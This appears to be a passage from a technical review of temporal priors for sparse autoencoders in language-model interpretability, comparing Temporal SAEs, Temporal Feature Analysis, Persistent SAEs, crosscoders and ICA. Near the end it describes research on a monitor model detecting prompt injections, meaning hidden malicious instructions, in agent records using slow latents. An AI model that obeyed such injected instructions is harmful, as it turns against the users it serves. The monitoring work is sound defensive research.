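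The calcium prior could do more damage. A feature might be active at strength 1 on every token inside a quotation and turn off as soon as the quotation ends, giving 1, 1, 1, 0 over four tokens. Deconvolution with g = 0.9 gives a final event of −0.9, but the model requires events to be nonnegative. OASIS with λ = 0 would therefore replace the sequence with 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, which shows substantial activity on the token where the feature was off and too little on the tokens before it. Calcium has to fade, but a feature may simply stop, so the constraint that removed an error from the calcium trace would introduce one here.

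A smaller g would reduce the error for this feature, and g = 0 would remove the error by dropping the temporal prior. Other features might well persist and fade, so a single rate for the whole dictionary is hard to justify. A weaker prior that favours similar values on neighbouring tokens would allow a feature to end abruptly, but it would fit somewhat less well.

DUNL's use of known event times may be the easiest part to borrow. Much as the olfactory researchers controlled their odour pulses, an experimenter can write text that switches to French at a chosen token, then estimate how the model's activations respond over the tokens that follow. This would measure the response shape for French instead of assuming one. It works only for concepts the experimenter thought to include, so it misses the unexpected features that a safety audit is often meant to find.

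## Measuring temporal structure in language model activations

A temporal prior helps only if the data have the structure it assumes. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked for such structure in the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers. They found that activations depend heavily on the preceding text and that their statistics change as a text goes on. Neither finding shows whether any single feature changes slowly.

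### Dimension, autocorrelation and context

The first measurement concerns how many directions the activations occupy. Lubana and colleagues took the activations at one token position from many texts, scaled each to length one, and computed the average of xxᵀ. If μᵢ are the eigenvalues of that matrix, which sum to 1, the effective rank is

effective rank = 1 / Σ μᵢ²

Activations that vary equally along k perpendicular directions have eigenvalues of 1/k and an effective rank of k. If nearly all the activations point the same way, the effective rank is close to 1. Lubana and colleagues chose effective rank after finding that standard estimators of dimension were too slow or reached a ceiling.

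The effective rank rose steadily with token position. The control was a stationary surrogate, a version of the data whose statistics do not depend on position, made by shuffling the activations within each text. The surrogate's effective rank stayed nearly constant, so the rise depends on where in the text the activations come from.

Lubana and colleagues interpret the rise in effective rank as growth in the number of concepts needed to explain an activation, but it could also occur because texts become more different from one another while the number of features active in each stays the same. Suppose each text's activation at some position contains exactly one feature, drawn with equal probability from 100 perpendicular ones. The effective rank is 100, even though one latent is enough to explain each activation.

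The autocorrelation measure was the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. For comparison, a surrogate replaced the similarity at each lag with its average over all positions. In the real data, the similarities varied noticeably with position, which means the activations are non-stationary. The activations also contain a good deal of slow variation. In short children's stories, about half of the signal's energy came from components that take 20 tokens or more to complete a cycle, compared with about a tenth for a signal with no temporal structure.

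The third measurement is how much of an activation can be explained by its context. Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the subspace spanned by the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection captured up to 80% of the variance.

The projection uses the current activation to choose the weights on the earlier ones, so it is not a forecast. Some of the 80% would arise even without any relevant context. A Gemma-2-2B activation has 2,304 coordinates, so 500 random directions would capture about 22% of its variance. Activations from 500 unrelated tokens would probably capture more, since activations are larger in some directions than others. The excess over a baseline, which the paper also plots, is therefore more informative than the 80%.

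### The independence assumption in the SAE loss

A standard SAE makes no use of this structure. Its loss over a text of T tokens is a sum with one pair of terms per token:

loss = Σₜ ‖xₜ − D̂ẑₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(ẑₜ)

R is the activity penalty, such as the sum of the latents. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising exp(−loss), and the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(−loss) = ∏ₜ exp(−‖xₜ − D̂ẑₜ‖²) × ∏ₜ exp(−λR(ẑₜ))

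By Bayes' rule, the probability of the latents given the activations is proportional to the probability of the activations given the latents (the likelihood) times the prior probability of the latents. The first product has the form of the likelihood, with Gaussian noise. The second product is the prior. It has a separate factor for each token, and every factor is the same function, so it treats the latents at different tokens as independent and identically distributed. The prior therefore doesn't depend on token order, and ten activations of a latent have the same prior probability whether they occur on consecutive tokens or on tokens from unrelated texts.

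Lubana and colleagues extend the argument to SAEs that limit the number of active latents directly, and conclude that standard SAEs are built on the assumption that L0 has the same distribution at every position. The assumption is strictest in top-k SAEs, which use exactly k latents on every token. The BatchTopK variant fixes only the average over a batch, so it can use more latents on late tokens if necessary.

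An independence prior does not force the fitted latents to be independent. Similar activations still produce similar latents, so latents computed from real text are correlated over time. But the SAE can't use a feature's presence on neighbouring tokens as evidence when the feature is weak. For one latent whose direction is perpendicular to the others, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = max(0, a − λ/2), where a is the feature's true strength. With λ = 0.8, a feature that stays active for five tokens appears as three separate events:

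| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature strength | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Latent | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that latents for concepts often fire at scattered positions across a context. Some of the gaps between firings could be places where weak activity was lost, although some features may really come and go.

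### Nearby activations with different latents

Lubana and colleagues also prove that when K, the number of active latents in an SAE (its L0), is below the local dimension of the data and reconstruction error is low, some neighbouring activations must use different sets of latents. They call this support switching. The local dimension is the number of independent directions in which an activation can vary slightly and still be one that the model produces. With K active latents, the reconstruction can vary in only K directions unless the set of active latents changes.

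Suppose activations have two coordinates, point anywhere between 0 and 60 degrees, and vary in length. Their local dimension is 2. An SAE that allows one active latent might place its latents at 15 and 45 degrees and use whichever is closer. An SAE that allows two could place them at 0 and 60 degrees and reconstruct every activation exactly. The table shows both codes for two activations of length one, which are only 0.035 apart:

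| | Activation at 29° | Activation at 31° |
|---|---|---|
| One active latent (15° or 45°) | 0.97 and 0 | 0 and 0.97 |
| Two active latents (0° and 60°) | 0.59 and 0.56 | 0.56 and 0.59 |

If an activation drifts slowly from 29 to 31 degrees over a passage, one latent in the first SAE turns off and another turns on, so the gradual change looks sudden to anyone reading the latents. Lubana and colleagues connect this to feature splitting, in which several latents divide up what could be one feature.

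A single latent at 30 degrees would represent both of these activations almost perfectly, but would miss a quarter of the squared length of those at 0 and 60 degrees. Switching is therefore necessary only across differences larger than the acceptable error. The paper's main text also states the result for K equal to the local dimension, but the proof does not cover that case, and the result can fail there. For example, activations that vary only in strength along one direction have a local dimension of 1 and need only one latent.

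The rise in effective rank does not show that SAEs for language models are in this situation. In the example with 100 possible features, the effective rank is 100, but each activation can vary only in the strength of its one feature, so the local dimension is 1. To show that L0 is too small, researchers would have to estimate the local dimension from close neighbours and compare it with L0 at the same position.

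### Token order and physical time

A neuron's calcium level in each frame depends on its past only through the previous frame, so its correlation with earlier frames falls by a constant factor per frame. Attention lets a language model's activations depend directly on tokens much further back, so a name from 300 tokens ago can affect the current activation more than the previous word does.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, explain that correlations typically decay exponentially in a process where each step depends only on the last, while hierarchical structure, such as phrases within sentences within paragraphs, typically produces a power law. The two can look alike at short lags. For example, 0.9^τ and τ^(−0.5) are 0.35 and 0.32 at a lag of τ = 10, but about 0.00003 and 0.1 at τ = 100. A calcium prior with its rate fitted on nearby tokens would therefore miss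 nearly all of the long-range dependence. Cagnetta and Acevedo also cite a 2023 study by Skrill and Norman-Haignere, which found that the influence of earlier tokens decays roughly exponentially in early layers and as a power law in deeper ones.

Cagnetta and Acevedo tested how hierarchy affects a small transformer with known sources. They generated 32-token sequences from a binary tree of hidden symbols, in which each symbol governs a span of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. The trained model's autocorrelation fell in steps where spans end, dropping in the third layer by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8. The symbol for the first four tokens accounted for 99% of the activation's variance at token 4, then 70%, 36% and 16% over the next three tokens. This decline resembled the decay of a calcium signal, but it ended abruptly at token 8, where the larger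 span was complete and the symbol accounted for less than 1% of the variance. The result comes from one artificial grammar and one training run, but it shows that a model can hold information for as long as the text's structure requires and then drop it.

### Changing statistics as a source of information

SOBI and related methods assume that each source's variance and autocovariance stay constant. If these change with position, a lagged covariance matrix averaged over a whole text mixes different relationships. A few tokens with very large activations make this worse. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that these tokens, which include the first of every text, have activation vectors ten to a hundred times longer than the rest. Covariance depends on squared values, so one such token can count as much as 100 to 10,000 ordinary ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo clipped extreme values before computing autocorrelations.

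Changing variances can also help to separate sources. In the earlier two-sensor example, both sources had variance 1, so the ordinary covariance matrix contained no information about the 45-degree rotation. Suppose the first source's variance rises to 3 later in the recording. Each channel then has variance (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the covariance between them is (3 − 1)/2 = 1:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
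| x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 |

The eigenvectors are again (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with eigenvalues 3 and 1, so they identify the sources without using a time lag. This works even for Gaussian sources. Hyvärinen and Morioka's segment-based method applies the same principle to nonlinear mixtures.

For a language model, one could compute a covariance matrix at each token position across many texts and compare the matrices. To separate the features this way, their variances must change by different factors, since doubling both variances in the example would only double the identity matrix. Each feature must also keep the same direction at every position, and Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that nothing forces a model to do this. The measurements in *Priors in Time* show that the overall statistics change, but they don't establish either condition.

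Other temporal assumptions may also help. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends SAEs to model both delayed and simultaneous causal relations between concepts, and its framework has identifiability guarantees. These guarantees apply to a real model only to the extent that it meets the framework's assumptions.

### Whether single features are slow

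High autocorrelation of whole activations is weak evidence about individual features. If features have perpendicular directions and are uncorrelated, the autocorrelation of the whole activation is the average of the features' autocorrelations, weighted by their variances. A value of 0.8 could mean that every feature has an autocorrelation of 0.8, or that one feature that is constant within each text supplies 80% of the variance and all the others change at random. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) makes the same point in arguing for measuring features individually.

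Even a single feature's autocorrelation can be misleading. Suppose a feature is active on a random half of the tokens in half of all texts, and never active in the rest. Within a text, its state on one token gives no information about its state on the next. Over all texts, it is active on a quarter of tokens, so its variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the covariance between two tokens of the same text is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. Its autocorrelation is then 1/3 at every nonzero lag, which could be mistaken for very long memory.

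Cagnetta and Acevedo found this kind of effect in real models. In the deepest layers of the five models they studied, autocorrelation levelled off at a positive value across the whole context. In one of these models, Gemma 2 2B, the plateau remained when they shuffled the tokens within each text and disappeared when they subtracted each text's average activation, so it came from an offset shared by the whole text rather than from slow decay. Such offsets probably contribute to the 80% in *Priors in Time* as well, since earlier activations from the same text share them.

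A convincing test would measure activations along one feature's direction in text where the feature's concept starts and stops at known tokens. It would subtract each text's average activation and compare the result with shuffled text. The direction should come from a method that does not favour features that change slowly. Two existing studies do parts of this.

Cagnetta and Acevedo used standard SAEs to count how many consecutive tokens a latent stays active. For the 1,000 most active latents in each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average run grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in deeper ones. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, the average stayed between 1.1 and 1.3, so the growth reflects temporal order. Most runs are very short, but a few latents had average runs of tens of tokens.

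These counts probably understate how long features last because, as in the five-token example, a brief gap can split one run into two. Typically, 5 to 11% of a latent's runs ended in a one-token gap before the latent fired again. Merging the runs on either side of these gaps raised the average run length in a layer by 10 to 44%.

As a further check, they removed one persistent latent's direction from the activations during its longest runs. This lowered autocorrelation within those runs by 3 to 13%, depending on the model, while removing a latent that was active but not persistent lowered it by at most 0.7%. Part of the difference is due to size, since the persistent latents in Gemma 2 9B typically accounted for about four times as much of the activation's squared length as the non-persistent ones.

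Luo and colleagues avoided the problem of gaps by measuring the activation's projection onto a latent's direction, whether or not the latent was active. For each latent they computed

R(τ) = (average projection τ tokens after the latent fires − overall average) / (average projection when it fires − overall average)

R is 1 when the signal has fully persisted and 0 when it has returned to normal. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, R fell more slowly in natural documents than in a control that joined sentences from different documents, and its rate of decline varied widely between latents. This is the more direct evidence that some directions carry information beyond the tokens where their latents fire.

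R still does not separate memory from frequency. For the feature that fires at random in half of all texts, R is (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 1/3 at every lag. The control that joins sentences from different documents cannot distinguish this effect from real persistence between sentences, because it removes both. Under superposition, the projection also picks up other features with overlapping directions, which may belong to the same topic.

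The measurements support a prior that lets features differ in timescale, including many with almost no memory, over one that uses a single decay rate for the whole dictionary. When Luo and colleagues let an SAE learn a timescale for each latent, most were short and a small minority were long. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead assumes that high-level features stay consistent across nearby tokens. The few latents with long timescales are compatible with that assumption, but someone would still have to check that they represent high-level features.

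The appropriate prior may also depend on the layer. Runs grew longer on average mainly over the first half of each network, then levelled off or shortened slightly near the end. Temporal Feature Analysis, a method by Lubana and colleagues, splits an activation into a part predicted from context and a part that is new. The predicted part made up most of the activation in the middle layers, but not at about 81% of the depth of Llama-3.1-8B. Lubana and colleagues suggest that standard SAEs may suit such late layers.

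## Fitting a sparse dictionary with a temporal prior

Interpretability researchers have added temporal priors to sparse dictionaries in several ways. One method encourages latents to have similar activations on adjacent tokens, another predicts part of each activation from earlier ones, a third learns a decay rate for each latent, and a fourth encodes several tokens together. A slow latent from one of these methods may correspond to a slow feature of the model, or it may be slow only because of the method.

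### Encouraging adjacent tokens to agree

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues divide the latents into two groups before training. The first 20% are meant for high-level information such as topic, which should change slowly. The other 80% are for whatever else a token needs, such as its grammar. With the subscript H marking the high-level group, the reconstruction loss is

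‖x − D̂_H ẑ_H − b‖² + ‖x − D̂ẑ − b‖²

The first term trains the high-level latents to reconstruct as much as they can alone, and the second trains all the latents to reconstruct together. Both terms come from the Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal prior. A Matryoshka SAE with the same 20–80 split therefore shows roughly what a Temporal SAE would learn without its temporal loss.

That temporal loss is contrastive, which means that it compares matching pairs with mismatched ones. Each training batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens, mostly from different texts. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level latents on the second token of pair i and those on the first token of pair j. The loss for pair i is

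−log [exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)]

Training averages this over all pairs, adds the same quantity with the two tokens' roles exchanged, and adds the result to the reconstruction loss. With only two pairs in the batch, the loss behaves as follows:

| High-level latents | Similarity to own neighbour | Similarity to the other text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same within a text, different between texts | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
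| Partly consistent | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Same everywhere | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |

Latents that never change agree perfectly on adjacent tokens, but the comparison with other texts gives them a high loss.

### What a smoothness score measures

To check the effect, Bhalla and colleagues computed a smoothness score. For each latent that fires in a text, they took the largest value of

|ẑₜ − ẑₜ₋₁| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖

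over the tokens, then averaged over latents and texts. Lower scores mean smoother latents. On Gemma-2-2B they found:

| | All latents | High-level 20% | Other 80% | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.75 |

The high-level latents became smoother, and explained variance did not fall. But the other latents became rougher, and the dictionary as a whole hardly changed. The temporal loss mostly sorted slow and fast activity into different groups of latents.

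The score depends only on the largest jump in activation between adjacent tokens. A latent with the values 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 stays active through a passage, and one with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 flickers, yet both score 1. A latent that rises and falls gradually, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 0.5, 0, scores 0.5. An accurate latent for text inside quotation marks switches on and off abruptly, so it would score no better than the flickering one.

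Bhalla and colleagues also report measures that count repeated fluctuations. One of these, a ratio of fast to slow variation, was 3.85 for the high-level latents and 7.94 for the same group in the Matryoshka SAE, so the high-level latents flicker less. But the loss trains them to agree on adjacent tokens, so successful training would produce low flicker whether or not the model has smooth features.

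Encouraging agreement between adjacent tokens was not enough on its own to get this result. In an ablation, Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with the squared difference between the high-level latents on adjacent tokens. On Pythia-160M, the smoothness score of the high-level group rose from 0.09 to about 0.16, which is worse than the Matryoshka SAE's 0.12. This may be because latents can reduce a squared difference just by becoming weaker, while cosine similarity ignores their size.

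Luo and colleagues later trained their own Temporal SAEs with the same 20–80 split. On Gemma-2-2B, they got the same scores as Bhalla and colleagues, 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the rest. On Pythia-160M, the high-level group scored 0.18 and the rest 0.11, reversing the order that Bhalla and colleagues had found (0.09 and 0.17). Luo and colleagues' persistence measure, R, did not clearly separate the two groups. Assigning a latent to the high-level group in advance evidently does not guarantee that it will change slowly.

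### Evidence the temporal loss did not train

Testing what the latents represent is more informative than measuring their smoothness. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the latents, on questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Probes on the Temporal SAE identified which subject and question a token came from considerably better than probes on the other SAEs, and identified its part of speech about as well. The Temporal SAE was trained without any of these labels.

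However, the gain in identifying the question may have little to do with slow change. The contrastive loss compares each token mostly with tokens from other texts, so latents can satisfy it just by identifying the text. In another ablation, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from up to about 25 tokens earlier. The smoothness score stayed the same, probe accuracy for the question rose by 0.11, and accuracy for the part of speech fell by 0.10. Pairing adjacent tokens was evidently not essential. If training also compared each token with distant tokens from the same text, identifying the text would no longer be enough, and the latents would have to track changes within it.

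Bhalla and colleagues also tested steering with latents for 30 concepts. They increased one latent at a time while Gemma-2-2B wrote text, and had another language model grade the results. The high-level latents gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent than latents from the Matryoshka SAEs. At a high strength, a latent for medical case reports still produced a plausible case report, while its Matryoshka counterpart produced a long string of repeated digits. This shows that the high-level directions can usefully change the model's output over many tokens. However, the test suits these latents because they were trained to stay active, and steering keeps a latent active throughout the text.

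Other researchers have used the method to draw conclusions about training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies one Temporal SAE to a model at successive stages of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It reports that easy problems strengthened latents for direct answers and basic computation, and medium-difficulty problems also strengthened latents for multi-step reasoning. The comparison assumes that each latent keeps its meaning as the model changes, and a temporal prior does not help ensure this.

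### Separating the predictable part

Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana and colleagues, does not fix a group of slow latents. It uses one dictionary for both the part of an activation predicted from context, pₜ, and the new part, nₜ:

x̂ₜ = D̂(pₜ + nₜ)

An attention layer computes pₜ as a weighted average of encoded earlier activations. A sparse encoder then computes nₜ from what remains, xₜ − D̂pₜ. The loss is

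‖xₜ − D̂(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + λR(nₜ)

Standard SAEs treat all latents as independent over time, whereas this loss makes that assumption only for nₜ. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that it may be wrong even for nₜ. The sparsity penalty also applies only to nₜ, so pₜ can use thousands of latents at once.

They trained the method on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B and tested it on stories, web text and code. It explained 73 to 79% of the variance, about the same as the best standard SAE. The two parts contributed very differently:

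| | Share of the reconstruction's length | Variance explained by this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from context | 74–81% | 11–17% |
| New | 20–26% | 64–66% |

These columns can differ because variance does not include anything constant. Suppose the activations alternate between (10, 1) and (10, −1). The first coordinate accounts for nearly all of each vector's length but none of the variance. Much of the predicted part may similarly be an offset that changes little from token to token, so the 80% does not mean that context determines 80% of what an activation represents.

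The division between the predicted part, pₜ, and the new part, nₜ, also depends on how training goes. When Lubana and colleagues trained the predictor without nₜ, it explained 29 to 40% of the variance, more than twice as much as in the full model. In the full model, nₜ must therefore have captured some of what context could explain. In Llama-3.1-8B, nₜ often took over the reconstruction suddenly during training, until they changed the rule that selects its active latents. They suggest training pₜ to reconstruct the activation by itself and nₜ to reconstruct only what pₜ misses, which would make the division depend less on how training goes.

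To test whether the predicted part is slow, they divided the activations' variation over time into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. They then compared each half with the codes, using a measure that is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens:

| | Slow half | Fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

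The contrast is large, but pₜ is an average over earlier tokens, and averaging removes fast variation from almost any signal. The same concern applies to Lubana and colleagues' finding that the predicted part is similar for tokens within one event of a story and different between events. A fairer comparison would use a running average of the activations, or of a standard SAE's latents, instead of the unaveraged latents. If pₜ still matched the slow half or the events better than these averages did, the attention layer would be selecting relevant context and not just smoothing.

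One of Lubana and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain by smoothing. They gave the model a list of words generated by a random walk on a small graph, where each word stood for a node. After enough steps, the model predicted neighbouring nodes. They then replaced the representation of the last word with that of another node. When they used the predicted part for this swap, the model's next predictions changed to fit the graph for four of nine nodes, and no other code achieved this. The predicted part evidently contains information that the model uses, at least in this artificial task.

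An auditor would have trouble reading the slow information that the method was designed to extract. In a version that Luo and colleagues trained on about half as much data, the full code averaged 3,678 non-zero entries per token on Gemma-2-2B. It explained 62% of the variance, or 37% if the decoder used only the 320 entries that contributed most. A standard SAE with about 20 active latents explained 73%. The shorter training may partly account for this gap, but the number of entries is a more basic problem, because the slow information is in the part of the code that has no sparsity penalty.

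### A timescale for each latent

The Persistent SAE of Luo and colleagues has the closest resemblance to calcium imaging. Its encoder computes a sparse code aₜ from the current activation, as in a standard SAE. Each latent then combines its entry of that code with its own previous state:

hₜ = γhₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ)aₜ

The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states, and training minimises ‖xₜ − D̂hₜ − b‖². Each latent has its own γ, learned with the rest of the network.

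Calcium follows cₜ = g cₜ₋₁ + sₜ. The Persistent SAE's state follows the same equation, with γ in place of g and (1 − γ)aₜ in place of the new calcium sₜ. However, g describes a chemical process in the cell, while γ is the value that gives the best reconstruction. OASIS can also revise its estimates for earlier frames when later ones arrive, whereas the Persistent SAE runs only forward in time, and its encoder does not subtract what the state already contains.

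The equation shares calcium's difficulty with features that stop suddenly. If a feature is active for three tokens and aₜ matches its strength exactly, the state is:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature strength | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State with γ = 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| State with γ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

The slower latent misses the start of the feature and is almost as active just after the feature ends as just before. A larger aₜ could make the latent rise faster but, as with calcium, nothing can make it decay faster.

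Training mostly avoids this problem by choosing small values. The table converts some of them into half-lives, the number of tokens in which a state falls by half without new input:

| Latent | γ | Half-life in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Median, Pythia-160M | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 95th percentile, Pythia-160M | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Median, Pythia-12B | 0.34 | 0.6 |
| A latent for cosmology, Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 8 |
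| Highest value the method allows | 0.999 | 693 |

About 95% of the latents in Pythia-160M lose more than half their state by the next token. When Luo and colleagues forced the whole dictionary to share one decay constant γ, training reduced it to about 0.04, which leaves almost no memory. A single decay constant describes calcium in one cell well, but the best one for a whole dictionary of latents is so small that it nearly removes the temporal prior.

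The distribution of timescales was similar for different starting values and for training sequences of 32 to 512 tokens, but it shifted towards longer timescales in larger models. These checks compare whole distributions, so they don't show whether a given direction would get the same timescale after retraining.

### What learned timescales add

On Gemma-2-2B, the Persistent SAE explained 73% of the variance, the same as a standard SAE, but its decoder used more non-zero entries. Its encoder activates about 22 latents per token, but the states retain earlier activity, which brings the decoder's total to about 560. When Luo and colleagues kept only the 20 largest entries for each method, the Persistent SAE explained 68.9% of the variance and the standard SAE 71.7%.

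A temporal prior probably improves reconstruction only slightly. Luo and colleagues took a trained standard SAE and added a correction based on each latent's activity at an earlier token. With a lag of one token, this removed 0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M and 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. At 16 tokens, the gain in Gemma-2-2B was about 0.02%. Shuffled text gave no gain, so the effect is real, but it is a weak signal for learning long timescales.

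Smoothness is again misleading. On Gemma-2-2B, the slowest 1% of latents scored 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the standard SAE. But aₜ in the same latents scored 0.26, rougher than the standard SAE. As Luo and colleagues point out, the update multiplies every change by 1 − γ, so a slow latent's state is smooth partly by construction.

They obtained stronger evidence by joining exam questions from different subjects and training probes to identify the subject at each token. To test whether learning timescales and latents together matters, they also added running averages to a standard SAE after training. The table gives the probes' accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

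| Latents from Gemma-2-2B | 1% of latents | All latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Standard SAE, running average with γ = 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Standard SAE, timescales learned afterwards | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE, slowest latents first | 0.80 | 0.83 |

For the first two rows, the 1% was chosen at random. Joint learning concentrated information about the topic in about 164 slow latents, which would help someone inspecting them by hand. When the probe could use every latent, though, a plain running average did better than the Persistent SAE. That average would make a poor dictionary, since it explained only 25% of the variance, or 33% with a refitted decoder. But it takes little compute and is a strong alternative for anyone who only wants to know the topic.

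The slow latents were also harder to interpret individually. A language model wrote a description of each latent and then used it to predict where the latent would fire. On Gemma-2-2B, these predictions scored 0.79 for slow latents and 0.89 for fast ones. New activity in slow latents also occurred disproportionately on punctuation and conjunctions, so the words where a slow latent fires may reveal little about what its state represents.

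### Encoding several tokens together

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of latents to reconstruct several related activations. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies the idea to different positions in a text. For a window of W tokens, a crosscoder loss of the usual kind would be

Σₖ ‖xₜ₊ₖ − D̂ₖẑ − bₖ‖² + λ Σ|ẑᵢ|, with k running from 0 to W − 1

Each latent then has a separate direction for every position in the window, like a spike-sorting template, and does not require slowness. One latent could represent a question mark followed by the start of an answer, even if the two tokens have very different activations. A fixed window is less suited to a topic that may last for ten tokens or a thousand.

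The same paper introduces TempBench, a set of artificial and real-world tasks for comparing methods for finding temporal structure. Temporal crosscoders did best in both artificial settings but only two of the four real-world ones, which suggests that the best temporal prior depends on what one wants to find.

The most notable result is that temporal crosscoders detected backtracking, when a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step, at a 40% higher rate than conventional SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it. Backtracking spans several tokens, so a method that encodes them together has an obvious advantage. A useful control would give a conventional SAE the same window, for example by averaging its latents or passing them all to one probe. Any remaining difference would be due to the crosscoder's latents rather than the extra context.

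### A dictionary that ignores token order

Methods without a temporal prior may find some of the same structure as temporal methods. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied independent component analysis to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected a million activations per layer from randomly chosen token positions, whitened them, and searched for the rotation that made the outputs as non-Gaussian as possible. Each activation reflects the text before it, but the method does not use the order of the sampled activations.

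Standard software for this method does not work well on language models, partly because a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. Liu and Han therefore scaled every activation to length one. They also accepted a layer once 95% of its components had stabilised, and tried fewer components if the layer did not reach that threshold. In GPT-2 Small, these changes raised the number of usable layers from two to ten out of twelve and reduced total iterations by 21.5%.

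The resulting components were more non-Gaussian than the directions in public SAEs. They were also competitive with those SAEs in sparse probing, which tests whether a few components can identify a concept. They did better than the SAEs, when the number of components was small or moderate, in a test that removes chosen components and measures whether the effect is confined to one concept. The method finds at most one component per dimension, or 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 16,384 latents in the temporal dictionaries. Under superposition, it would have to miss or merge many features.

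Liu and Han also found that their components were often strongly active on many tokens related to a concept, while SAE latents tended to fire on isolated tokens. Since their method has no temporal prior, the scattered firing of SAE latents may come partly from enforcing sparsity on every token, not only from ignoring token order. One could measure the value of token order directly by starting from the same whitened activations and choosing the rotation with SOBI instead. The two sets of components would have the same number of dimensions and the same training data, and would differ only in the assumption used to separate them.

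### Latents that stay active after the text changes

Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The Temporal SAE's most active latents changed at the boundaries between passages, but some kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model may have retained information about the earlier passage.

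A Temporal SAE has no memory of its own because its encoder uses only the current activation, so something in that activation must make the latent fire. It could be information that attention has retrieved from the earlier passage, or something both passages share, to which the latent responds because the contrastive loss favours latents that stay active over many tokens. Running the later passage through the model without the earlier one would help to distinguish these explanations. If the latent fires just as strongly, its firing does not depend on the earlier passage. If it fires only when the biology question comes first, and not after other texts of the same length, retrieval from the earlier passage is the better explanation.

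The state in a Persistent SAE fades gradually, so some activity will remain after a boundary even if the model has dropped the information completely. Luo and colleagues examined this using a text with one sentence on each of four subjects. They compared tokens by the cosine similarity of their slow latents, after subtracting the average over the text. The similarity was 0.57 higher within a subject than between subjects for the states, but only 0.03 higher for the new activity aₜ. They interpret this as useful accumulation of weak evidence. But the states of neighbouring tokens are averages of largely the same inputs, so they would be similar even if those inputs were noise. Repeating the comparison after shuffling aₜ across the whole text would show how much similarity the averaging creates.

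The same question affects their proposed safety application, detecting prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. Luo and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B to monitor records of another model working as an agent. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and tested it up to 350 tokens later. Standard SAE latents and fast latents detected the injection best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance, while the slow latents retained a clearer signal. Pushing the monitor's activations in a direction built from the slow latents also made it more likely to report an injection.

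Stored state can explain only part of this. A latent with γ = 0.92 keeps about 1.5% of its state after 50 tokens and almost none after 350. Unless the probe relies on latents with much larger coefficients, the later signal must come from the same latents becoming active again, which Luo and colleagues also consider likely. Setting every state to zero at the end of the untrusted text would separate the two effects. If detection continued after this reset, the information would be coming from the monitor model itself. The experiment also needs a running average of standard SAE latents as a baseline, because one did well at identifying subjects.

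### Events that last one token

A prior that favors slow signals could also hide brief ones. In a Temporal SAE, the high-level and low-level latents share a budget of about 20 active latents per token. A latent that stays active through a passage takes up part of that budget on every token, leaving less for brief events. If no active latent represents a brief event, the event becomes part of the reconstruction error.

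The Persistent SAE reduces this problem because its limit applies only to new activity, so a lasting state doesn't count against the limit again. But a slow latent responds weakly to a brief event. With γ = 0.9, an input of 1 on a single token raises the state by only 0.1. The model represents the event properly only if a fast latent is available for it. Temporal Feature Analysis can put the event in the sparse new part when it first occurs, but any later trace may be spread over thousands of entries in the predicted part.

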